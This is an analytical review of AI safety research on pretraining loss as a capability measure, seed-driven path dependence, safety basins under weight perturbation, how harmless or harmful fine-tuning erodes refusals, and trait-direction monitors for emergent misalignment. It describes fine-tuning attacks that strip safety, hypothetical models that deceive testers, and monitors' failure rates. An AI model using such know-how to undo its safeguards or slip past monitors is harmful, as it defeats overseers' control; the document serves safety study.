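GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores span 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

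Most of the difference comes from training models to reason at length before they answer. Writing out a chain of thought can help a model solve a problem that it could not solve in one step. It does not lower the model's pretraining loss, because that loss measures how well the pretrained model predicts each token of existing text.

Two capability indices show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's losses. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use additional output, and progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly moves. OpenAI's progress would then have come mainly from better use of output before 2026 and more from pretraining afterward. METR presents this as a hypothesis in an unfinished research note. If it is correct, describing a model's capability takes at least two numbers, and we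 could not tell from benchmark scores alone which of them had changed.

### 278 runs with nearly the same loss

Commercial models differ from one another in many ways at once. For a more controlled comparison, Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training data.

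The models learned about 5,175 real cities from facts such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, without coordinates, so a model had to infer the map from the relations between cities. The pretraining data covered seven kinds of geometric task and freely mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on the new task of giving the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions mixed cities from both groups, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

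The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Models with lower loss tended to generalise better, but the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.41, so loss accounted for only 17% of the variance in accuracy.

Loss was of little use for picking out good runs. Only 15 of the 278 models scored 0.30 or more. The 27 models with the lowest loss, about a tenth of the total, included two of these 15. A random choice of 27 models would include 1.5 of them on average, and at least two about 44% of the time.

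Accuracy on new examples with all four cities in one group was no better than pretraining loss as a guide to accuracy on mixed groups. The median model reached 0.89, and many models with high scores failed on mixed groups. A developer who checked only the pretraining loss and performance on familiar kinds of question would have had no warning of these failures.

The correlation is weaker across this narrow range of losses than it would be across models of very different quality. Loss could therefore fail to rank these 278 models and still distinguish a very good model from a very bad one. But developers often have to choose between models with similar losses, and the experiment gives good reason not to rely on loss alone for that choice.

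### Changing the representation

Yang and Park suspected that the models differed in their representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode each city. In a model that generalised well, these patterns formed a usable map of the world. They tested this by changing the representations directly.

1. They supplied a model with the true coordinates of every city throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. In a separate version of the setup, this raised accuracy on mixed groups from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates, which gave each city a consistent but wrong position, left it at 0.17.
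2. They took two models that generalised badly and trained their internal activity to match that of one of the best models. After fine-tuning, the two reached 0.28 and 0.27.
3. They instead trained the same two models to match the good model's outputs. The models became more similar to it in their next-token predictions, but accuracy stayed at about 0.07.

Before output matching, the bad models already agreed with the good one on the most likely next token 81% of the time. Matching raised the agreement to 83% or 84% but didn't improve how the bad models responded to fine-tuning. Pretraining loss summarises only next-token predictions, so it can't contain the information that separated these models.

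Loss therefore lacks closure under fine-tuning, meaning that two models with the same loss can change differently when trained on the same data. The output of the two-weight network lacked closure in the same way, since its current value did not determine its later values.

The experiment also suggests that accuracy on familiar examples is a better measurement when fine-tuning penalises changes to a model's representations. When Yang and Park added this penalty, the models with poor maps could no longer fit even familiar examples. Accuracy on those examples ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed groups rose from 0.51 to 0.67. The difference had not shown up under ordinary fine-tuning because the models with poor maps could distort them until they fitted the examples.

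Reading answers directly from a pretrained model's internal activity, before any fine-tuning, also selected good runs better than loss did, but the top tenth by this measure contained only seven of the 15 good runs. Yang and Park found no formula that reliably uses a model's representation to predict how well it will generalise.

They repeated part of the work on the Pythia language models. They taught the models invented facts, such as where a person lives and which country a city is in, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Ten models with 160 million parameters that differed only in random seed scored between 0.21 and 0.32 after fine-tuning, and models with 410 million parameters scored between 0.30 and 0.54. Copying the internal activity of a strong model's deep layers raised the worst of the smaller models from 0.22 to 0.40. Penalising changes at the same layer without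 copying anything raised it only to 0.26.

These results show that equal loss is no reason to assume that fine-tuning will affect two models in the same way. But the models are all tiny by current standards, and the tasks test a skill rather than safe conduct, so the results do not show that two frontier models with equal loss would differ in honesty or obedience.

### What stayed stable across fifty Pythia runs

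*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a broader study of Pythia, is more reassuring. It added 45 newly trained models to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every model trained on the same collection of English text for 143,000 steps.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds and followed predictable scaling laws. The models went through the same phases of learning at about the same training steps. Their representations of grammar, names and sentiment held similar amounts of information across seeds, and how these representations developed in small models predicted well how they developed in larger ones.

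Only two runs had unusual accuracy, both at the largest size, and they were the only two whose training loss spiked suddenly. The spikes were a warning, but the final loss alone would not have shown them.

The individual answers were much less stable than the averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. κ stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000 onward. On questions with four equally popular answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time, so they could each get half the questions right and still disagree on more than a third of them.

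Measures of gender bias also varied considerably between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models. They may be right, but unreliable benchmarks are a practical difficulty for safety work, where tests are often small and the behaviour of interest is rare.

The two studies are compatible, and they share models. van der Wal and colleagues mostly measured average skill on tasks close to ordinary text, while Yang and Park measured how models generalise to new combinations after further training. The two runs with loss spikes might explain some of the spread that Yang and Park found at 410 million parameters, but they can't explain the spread at 160 million, where no run stood out in the earlier study.

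### Path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which a finished model depends on random details of its training, such as its initial weights and the order of its data. If a developer repeats the training with a new seed, traits with little path dependence will be much the same in the second model, while traits with a lot may differ.

Several safety arguments assume, often without saying so, that path dependence is low:

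- **Testing one run to learn about another.** A developer may train a model, find it safe and conclude that the recipe is safe. The conclusion covers the next model only if the recipe reliably produces the same behaviour.
- **Predicting goals from simplicity.** Some arguments, both hopeful and pessimistic, hold that training will find whichever solution is simplest among those that fit the data. The free-energy comparison of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues has this form. It compares the solutions themselves and leaves out the route by which gradient descent reaches one of them.
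- **Setting a threshold by loss.** A rule that treats all models at a given loss as equally risky assumes that their routes to that loss do not matter.

Other arguments assume high path dependence. Some researchers hope to give a model good values early, before it can deceive its developers, so that it keeps those values as it grows more capable. This plan works only if early training has lasting effects. If it does, a bad goal that formed early could also survive later safety training, for instance in a model that behaves well because it has learned that it is being tested.

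Yang and Park have some evidence that the order of training data can have effects that later training does not easily undo. They pretrained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and these models formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning on the missing relations did not join the maps, and none of the 25 fine-tuned models generalised to mixed groups of cities. Models pretrained on both kinds of relation together could form a joint map.

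Lucky initial weights alone don't explain this. Yang and Park combined the initial weights of one run with the data order of another. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with a different data order, or how well its data order did with different initial weights. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models near the boundary between good and bad.

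Neural network training is more path dependent for some models and properties than for others. Average accuracy in the Pythia models depended little on the seed, individual answers depended on it moderately, and generalisation in the city models depended on it heavily. Nobody has comparable evidence about the goals or honesty of frontier models, because companies rarely train such an expensive model more than once.

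Small models can give a developer some idea of how many training runs it would need. Suppose a dangerous trait appeared in 5.4% of runs, the same share as the good runs in Yang and Park. A developer who trained and tested a single model would miss the trait about 95% of the time, and would need about 54 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Path dependence matters less if the developer releases the same model it tested, but it still limits what the developer can learn from those tests about the successor.

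### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI proposes giving pretraining loss a formal role in safety policy because, Pachocki argues, progress in training better compressors is key to understanding the pace of AI. OpenAI published its own losses despite the advantage this gives competitors, because Pachocki considers shared safety measures urgent. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

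Loss has an advantage over computing power, the obvious alternative, because it reflects better methods as well as more computing power. A limit on computing power would miss improvements in method, which McCandlish's disclosure indicates have been large. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes makes this argument, but is not sure that perplexity is the right measure.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve in response. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit, which oaoage summarises:

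1. Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning.
2. A developer can shift the number by changing how it organises training or formats the evaluation.
3. A limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models capable.

Because of the first drawback, a limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In a passage Faisal quotes, Kaplan writes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A safety limit depends on the most a model can do, because it is meant to guarantee that the models it permits are not too capable.

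Two measures could partly prevent companies from gaming the loss. Regulators could remove the effect of the tokenizer by counting the total bits needed to encode a fixed text, instead of the average loss per token. An outside auditor could keep that text secret, so that companies could not train on it or adjust their data to suit it. These measures would also make losses comparable between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which at present each measure loss on their own data.

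No change to the measurement would solve the problem of reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's objection that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods, which might let them advance quickly once the limit rose.

Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measures cover more of what matters for safety, including a model's ability to escape control, which loss does not measure. They are also harder to forecast, because a developer can estimate a model's loss before training it but has to train the model before running most of Kaplan's tests.

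The two positions are closer than they seem, since Pachocki's limits would include other measurements and Kaplan supports sharing losses. A sensible arrangement could use loss forecasts to decide when a company must prepare for new tests, and the test results to decide whether it may continue. If a forecast missed a jump in capability from reinforcement learning, the warning would come late, so the company would also need to repeat the tests during reinforcement learning.

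Anyone who sets a limit on loss must also choose the number. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's curve. OpenAI could identify 0.76 as the level at which its models began to produce major mathematical results only after the models had produced them. It expects transformative capabilities near 0.70, but this is a guess based on the record of one company's models, and it does not specify what those capabilities will be.

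## Maps of how far fine-tuning can move a model before safety fails

Two models with almost the same pretraining loss can respond very differently to fine-tuning, so a developer needs another measure to predict whether safety training will survive. One possible measure is the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights. If every model within some distance of a safe model were also safe, a company could approve a customer's fine-tuned version by measuring how far the weights had moved. Researchers have mapped these distances for several language models and found that the safe distance depends greatly on the direction in which the weights move.

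### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) mapped the safety of four open models by randomly changing their weights and measuring how often they still refused harmful requests. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, all from 2023 and 2024, with seven or eight billion parameters each.

1. They drew a random direction, with a number from a bell curve for every weight.
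2. They rescaled each layer's part of the direction to the length of that layer's own weights, so a step of 0.1 changes every layer by 10% of its length.
3. They moved the weights forward and backward along this direction by up to 0.5.
4. At each point they gave the model 80 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench and counted the answers that contained no standard refusal phrase. The share of such answers is the attack success rate.

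The attack success rate hardly changed near the original weights, but beyond a certain distance it jumped almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues called the flat region a safety basin and found one in all four models, though its width and depth varied. The basin was wider in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion one. The same shape appeared when they used different harmful requests, or a classifier instead of the refusal phrases. The basin surprised them because a few harmful training examples were already known to break a model's safety, which might suggest that any small change to an aligned model's weights could do the same.

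The edge of the basin mixes two kinds of failure, harmful answers and gibberish. At −0.25 along one direction, Llama 2 wrote fluently and began a guide to creating viruses. At −0.5 and +0.5 it produced only disconnected words, even for a harmless arithmetic question. Gibberish contains no refusal phrase, so this method counts it as a successful attack. In this case the model did stop refusing before it lost its fluency, at about 0.4.

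The basin depends on the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues summarise the basin with a score called VISAGE, which averages 100 minus the attack success rate over the sampled models that still refuse something. Removing the system prompt from an early Mistral model cut its score from 74 to 21 without changing the weights.

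VISAGE is a proposed measure of the risk from fine-tuning, meant to be computed in advance, but this use was tested on only two models. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89%. After a hundred examples, the rates were 95% and 97%. The model with the higher score complied less often, as predicted, but a random guess would rank two models correctly half the time, and both had lost nearly all their safety. The score also measures the average depth of the basin but not its width, which seems more relevant to how far a model can safely move.

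Peng and colleagues also showed that Llama 2 stayed safe when they fine-tuned it on a mix of 100 safe examples and 100 harmful ones. They say this is because the mixed data kept the model inside the basin. But their map counts a point as inside the basin if the model there is safe, so any model that stays safe is inside by definition. The basin would explain the result only if someone drew its boundary before the fine-tuning run.

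### Why random directions show so little

A wide basin along random directions is compatible with extreme fragility. Suppose safety depends equally on d of a network's n directions, and the damage is ½λ times the squared distance moved within them. A step of length s that lies entirely within those directions does damage ½λs². A random step spreads its squared length evenly over all n directions, so on average it does only

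½λs² · d/n

With d = 10 and n = one billion, this is one part in 100 million. A random step would have to be 10,000 times as long to do the same damage. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind and use it as a null model for harmless fine-tuning. The same averaging makes saddles look like minima in random slices of the loss landscape.

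Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random directions in parameter space with more dangerous ones. They tested safety, general knowledge, mathematics and coding, mainly in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used gradient-based training to search for the worst-case direction, the one that raised the loss most. For Qwen2.5-7B, they also followed the directions of three real fine-tuning runs.

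| Direction of movement | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Random | no loss of ability at first, then collapse |
| Developer's own further training | much like a random direction |
| Ordinary instruction data (Alpaca) | narrower basin with steeper sides |
| Ten steps on harmful data | safety fails rapidly, other abilities survive |
| Worst case | every ability fails at the smallest distance tried |

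Fine-tuning on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, also fits this pattern. The safety basin was much narrower in the direction of insecure-code fine-tuning than in the direction of secure-code fine-tuning, but the basins for general knowledge were about equally wide. A model could therefore leave the safe region while keeping its general knowledge.

The two groups disagree about whether abilities other than safety have basins. Peng and colleagues saw general knowledge decline gradually, whereas Chen and colleagues found flat regions for every ability they tested. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring, because scores based on the probability of the right answer change smoothly while pass-or-fail scores have plateaus. Suppose a model gives refusal a probability of 90% and always takes its most likely action. If noise lowers that probability to 55%, the model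 still refuses and its pass-or-fail score stays the same, although the model is now close to complying.

Chen and colleagues argue that the plateaus reflect more than this threshold, because the model kept refusing even when the noise changed the wording of its refusals. This is good evidence that the model tolerates some changes in its text. But a developer who tracks only the refusal rate could still get no warning before reaching a plateau's edge, and should also track the probability of refusal.

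### A basin with a long axis

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, looked for a direction in which a model can move safely. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its aligned version and called the difference the alignment direction. Llama 2 stayed safe when its weights moved a long way along this direction, but quickly became unsafe when they moved in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The researchers describe this result as a narrow safety basin. The safe stretch along the alignment direction must still end somewhere, because subtracting the full difference from the aligned model gives back the unaligned one.

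They then measured the angle between the alignment direction and the harmful ones. The cosine averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and they take this as evidence that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to alignment. The comparison is hard to interpret because their random directions evidently weren't independent draws over all the weights. In seven billion dimensions, such a draw typically has a cosine of about 0.00001 with any fixed direction, and theirs averaged about 700 times that. The harmful directions also exceed this theoretical value, so they overlap with alignment more than chance predicts.

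Their defence adds a penalty to the training loss for any movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. They tested it on training sets of 1,000 examples containing up to 20% harmful data. On average, it cut the share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1% and slightly raised accuracy on the intended task. With 20% harmful data, it cut the share of unsafe answers from 46.8% to 6.0%.

These are good results, but they don't show that the alignment direction matters. Almost all of any update is perpendicular to any single direction, so a penalty on everything except one direction is close to a penalty on total movement. A comparison with a penalty that spares a random direction instead could test whether the choice of direction makes a difference.

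### How curvature could bend fine-tuning toward danger

Safety often doesn't survive harmless fine-tuning. If the two were unrelated, it should survive, because the fine-tuning updates should be nearly perpendicular to the few directions that matter for safety. Springer and colleagues propose that fine-tuning starts out perpendicular to these directions and then curves toward them.

Their theory measures damage by how much the model's responses to safety-related prompts have changed. Near the original weights this is approximately

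½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where Δθ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix for those prompts. They assume that a few eigenvectors of F carry nearly all its weight. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is the Hessian of that loss, gradient flow moves the weights by

Δθ = −tg + ½t²Hg + …

The first term is the initial direction of travel, which is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions. The second term appears because the gradient changes as the weights move, and it can point along the sensitive directions. When it does, drift in those directions grows as t². Damage grows as the square of the drift, or t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

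A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let safety depend only on x, with damage 50x², and let the fine-tuning loss be −y − 0.1xy. At the start, with x = y = 0, the loss falls only along y. But gradient flow gives

dx/dt = 0.1y

dy/dt = 1 + 0.1x

so x begins to move as soon as y does.

| Time | Drift x | Damage 50x² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.201 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 32.9 |

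Such growth would look sudden, because only about 6% of the final damage would have occurred halfway through a run, compared with 25% if damage grew as t².

### What the quartic law assumes

The law rests on several assumptions:

- **The base model is optimal for every safety skill.** Its responses match the ideal ones exactly, so no change can improve it. An appendix weakens this requirement, but the weaker version still rules out any small step that noticeably improves safety. Peng and colleagues found such steps for a Vicuna model without its system prompt, which refused more often after slight random changes.
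- **Safety depends on few directions, and fine-tuning starts nearly perpendicular to them.** If some overlap exists at the start, damage initially grows as t², and the quartic term takes over later.
- **Curvature pulls the path into the sensitive directions.** Springer and colleagues assume that this pull has at least some minimum strength. They do not derive it from the properties of language models.
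- **Training follows gradient flow on a smooth loss.** Real training takes finite steps on small batches, usually with Adam.
- **The time is short.** The law holds up to some time t₀, which the theory does not specify.

The proof also has a gap, because its formula for damage omits terms that grow as the cube of the total distance moved. That distance grows as t, so the omitted terms can be as large as t³. The damage that the theorem is meant to guarantee grows only as t⁴. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴, so the omitted terms could cancel that damage.

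The two-weight model shows that this can happen. Suppose the safe models lie along the curve x = 0.05y² instead of the straight line x = 0, so that the damage is 50(x − 0.05y²)². This changes neither the Fisher matrix at the starting point nor the path of fine-tuning, so the main theorem's conditions all still hold. But the path and the curve of safe models now bend together, so the damage at time 2 is about 0.0002 instead of 2.0, and it grows as t⁸.

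In this example, a defence that removes the x part of every update would hold x at zero, because the pull toward x is visible in the gradient as soon as y has moved. Springer and colleagues, however, write that the second-order effect is "invisible to all existing defenses", including methods that remove the sensitive part of each update. Whether holding x at zero helps depends on the shape of the safe region.

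| Safe models | Damage at time 2, ordinary fine-tuning | Damage at time 2, x held at zero |
|---|---|---|
| along the line x = 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| along the curve x = 0.05y² | 0.0002 | 2.0 |

On the curve, the defence causes the damage because the sensitive direction turns as y changes. A second appendix in the paper allows for this turning but requires the pull to outweigh it. This is a substantial requirement because both effects grow as t². Without measurements of both, the theory shows how harmless fine-tuning could destroy safety, but not that it must.

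### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested whether safety depends on few directions and whether harmful fine-tuning runs overlap with them. They did not test the exponent.

For the first test, they compressed the weights of each module to 4,096 numbers and estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. A matrix built from 100 examples can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the small sample guaranteed some of the low dimensionality. The sharp drop among the leading eigenvalues is better evidence of low-dimensional structure.

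For the second, they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with three billion on seven datasets. They trained each model in full and also with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Another language model then rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. These are some of the ratings for Llama:

| Fine-tuning data | Full training | LoRA |
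|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| School mathematics | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

They compared these ratings with an overlap score, which applies the damage formula to the total change in the weights. In full training, the score separated the bad advice and the explicitly harmful data from the harmless data. It did not single out a set of ordinary-looking instructions that other researchers had selected because training on them breaks safety. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

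The successful part of this test supports the idea that sensitive directions exist, but the score has two weaknesses. It grows with the square of the distance moved, so a run that moves twice as far in the same direction scores four times as high. It also uses only the finished weights, so it doesn't show whether the path curved into the sensitive directions or headed there from the start. The two harmless LoRA runs in the table left Llama no more harmful than before, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that degradation is unavoidable.

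Testing the exponent would be fairly simple. A researcher could save the model at many points early in fine-tuning, measure how far its responses to harmful requests had changed, and plot the log of that change against the log of time. A slope near 4 would support the theory, while a slope near 2 would suggest that fine-tuning overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start. The exponent matters to developers because it determines how much warning they can expect from small early changes.

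### Safety that flattens and sharpens again

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, also used the Fisher matrix, but measured how it changes between stages of training. They compared a model before safety training, after safety training, and after further fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. At each stage, they used 100 harmful requests paired with refusals to compute every module's largest Fisher eigenvalue, which they call the safety sharpness.

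Safety training lowered the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. The harmless fine-tuning then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last few, by a factor of 11.2 in one module of the last layer. The corresponding sharpness for science questions, measured on a model trained to answer them, rose only by a factor of 1.2. Across the experiments, models that had refused nearly every harmful request complied with up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, while accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%.

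Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but that its last layers no longer turn this recognition into refusals. Two further results fit this explanation better than the idea that the model has lost its knowledge of what is harmful. The model's internal activity still contained a signal for refusal, although a signal for compliance now outweighed it. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase also halved the attack success rate without any retraining.

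The changes in sharpness are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues calculate sharpness from the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which shrinks as the model becomes more confident in refusing. Suppose a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of refusal is 1 − p, and the corresponding Fisher value is (1 − p)². Raising p from 50% to 95% lowers the Fisher value from 0.25 to 0.0025, a hundredfold fall. If p then drops to 83%, the Fisher value rises more than elevenfold.

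Part of the flattening may therefore mean only that the model had learned to refuse, especially since the test requests came from the dataset used for safety training. But a change in confidence alone would shift the sharpness of every layer in the same direction, and here the last layers became sharper while the middle ones became flatter. The location of the change is thus more informative than its size.

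Both papers use the Fisher matrix, but they measure different things. Springer and colleagues start with the sensitive directions of the aligned model and ask how far fine-tuning moves the weights into them. In their analysis, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of the weights. Guo and colleagues measure how sharply safety changes as the weights change, both before and after fine-tuning. They do not measure the path, its overlap with the sensitive directions, or the curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

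The two accounts could therefore both be true. In both, safety is concentrated in few directions, although Guo and colleagues measured that concentration before safety training. Their results still challenge using a single Fisher matrix for a whole run. If safety becomes 11 times as sharp in some places during fine-tuning, a map drawn at the start will underestimate the damage from later movement there. In the language of reduced descriptions, the starting map lacks closure. Measuring both the drift and the sharpness at frequent checkpoints of the same run could connect the two accounts.

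### Does the size of the basin bound the damage?

Chen and colleagues go further than mapping and prove a worst-case bound. They add random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight and let p be the model's average score under this noise, between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning then moves the weights a distance D in any direction, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The noise turns each model into a cloud of possible models. If D is small compared with σ, the clouds before and after fine-tuning overlap heavily, so their average scores can't differ much.

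The theorem makes no assumptions about the training data, the optimiser or the smoothness of the network, so it covers deliberate attacks as well as ordinary fine-tuning. But it applies only to the average score under noise, on one fixed set of prompts. The fine-tuned model could be less safe without noise, and someone who has the weights has no reason to add noise.

The bound is also extremely loose. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and a safety score of at least 0.9. The guarantee falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0038 and to 0.02 at a distance of 0.01, which they list as the radius of the guaranteed region. They also measured how far several kinds of training moved the weights of this model:

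| Training or region | Distance |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed region | 0.01 |
| Harmful data (AdvBench), very low learning rate | 0.071 |
| Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| From the base model to the released chat model | 26 |
| Developer's own further training | 152 |
| Typical length of the random noise | 251 |

Every training run in the table went well beyond the guaranteed region. An appendix to the paper gives σ as 0.03 instead of 0.003, but even with that value the guarantee would fall to 0.5 at a distance of 0.038, about half the length of the shortest run.

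Most of the gap between 0.01 and 251 comes from the number of dimensions. Noise of 0.003 on each of seven billion weights has a total length of 251, but it moves the model only about 0.003 along any one direction. If ten directions controlled safety, the noise would typically move the model about 0.0095 within them. The longer Alpaca run could match that if 0.3% of its length lay in those directions. A fine-tuned model can therefore lie far inside the radius of 251 and still have moved farther than the noise did in the directions that affect safety.

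A wider basin would strengthen the guarantee, but only in proportion to σ. The model would have to score 0.9 under noise of about 0.055 to keep the guarantee at 0.5 or better for the run on harmful data. Qwen's coding score had already fallen to zero with noise of only 0.006.

Chen and colleagues also conjecture that random noise does at least as much harm as benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. Their measurements contradict this if the two are compared when they move the weights equally far. In a language model with 127 million parameters, noise of 0.005 per weight raised the loss on the kind of text it was originally trained on from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning on other web text raised that loss to 3.51 after moving the weights only a hundredth as far.

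Training for robustness to noise may still help. The researchers trained another copy of the small model with noise added to its weights at every step, which widened its basin. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, this copy's loss on the original kind of text rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for the ordinary model. The noise-trained copy therefore forgot less, but the loss measures how well a model predicts web text, not how it responds to a dangerous request, and the bound is too loose to predict that response.

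## Low-dimensional indicators that a model's behaviour is changing

Loss and distance moved are poor guides to how a fine-tuned model will behave, so some researchers track quantities chosen to reflect behaviour or internal structure. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, the spread of a narrow bad habit to unrelated subjects. An indicator is most useful to a developer if researchers defined it before they knew the outcome and it rarely raises false alarms. Ideally, it would also react to bad traits that nobody had thought to test for.

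### Turning a trait into a direction

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and others introduced persona vectors, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to character traits. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows their method for two traits, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (making things up):

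1. Write system prompts that encourage the trait, and others that simply ask the model to be helpful.
2. Collect the model's answers to a set of questions under both kinds of prompt, and use a judge model to check which answers show the trait.
3. Average the activations over the answers that show the trait, and separately over those that don't.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

If v is the resulting vector, scaled to length 1, a model with average activation h scores h·v on the trait. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and fine-tuning moves the activation from (1, 2) to (2, 3). The score rises from 2.2 to 3.6. If the activation moves to (1.8, 1.4) instead, the score stays at 2.2, so it does not reflect the change.

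Before training on a dataset, a developer can also run the original model over the dataset's answers and compare their score for a trait such as "evil" with that of the model's own answers. A higher score would suggest that training on the data will strengthen the trait. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) warns that such scores may be unreliable for data unlike the text used to extract the vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method also fails to find a direction for some traits.

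Developers can at least extract these vectors early in training and keep using them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted early in a seven-billion-parameter model's pretraining still changed the intended traits when added to the finished model's activations.

### Seven directions as an alarm

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether trait directions could warn of emergent misalignment in four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they extracted directions in the models' activations for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every 10 steps of fine-tuning, they measured how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved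 along each direction.

They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned. For each model, they fitted a formula that predicts this percentage from the seven movements, using 48 runs on four datasets in total. They then tested the formulas on 36 runs with three other datasets, where 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous.

| What the monitor tracks | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
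|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main axis of movement among the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total movement of the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters. The method also matters. The seven-trait figures in the table come from a random forest, which can fit curved relationships. With the linear method used for the "evil" vector, the seven traits missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. Nghiem and colleagues tried three methods and the random forest did best on the test runs, so its results might be somewhat worse in a new test.

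Nearly half the test checkpoints were dangerous, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If only 1 in 100 checkpoints were dangerous, about a third of the seven-trait monitor's alarms would be correct, compared with under 4% of the "evil" vector's. A developer could tolerate the seven-trait monitor as a trigger for fuller tests that takes little compute, as Nghiem and colleagues propose.

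The alarm gives little advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, four triggered the alarm before the behaviour changed, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards.

### Movement that is not dangerous

One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in how the models moved among the seven traits. Much of this concentration would appear even if the models moved at random, because the seven trait directions overlap. In a null model with random movements of the same size, the 95th percentile for this share was about 54%. The real movements were therefore more concentrated than expected by chance.

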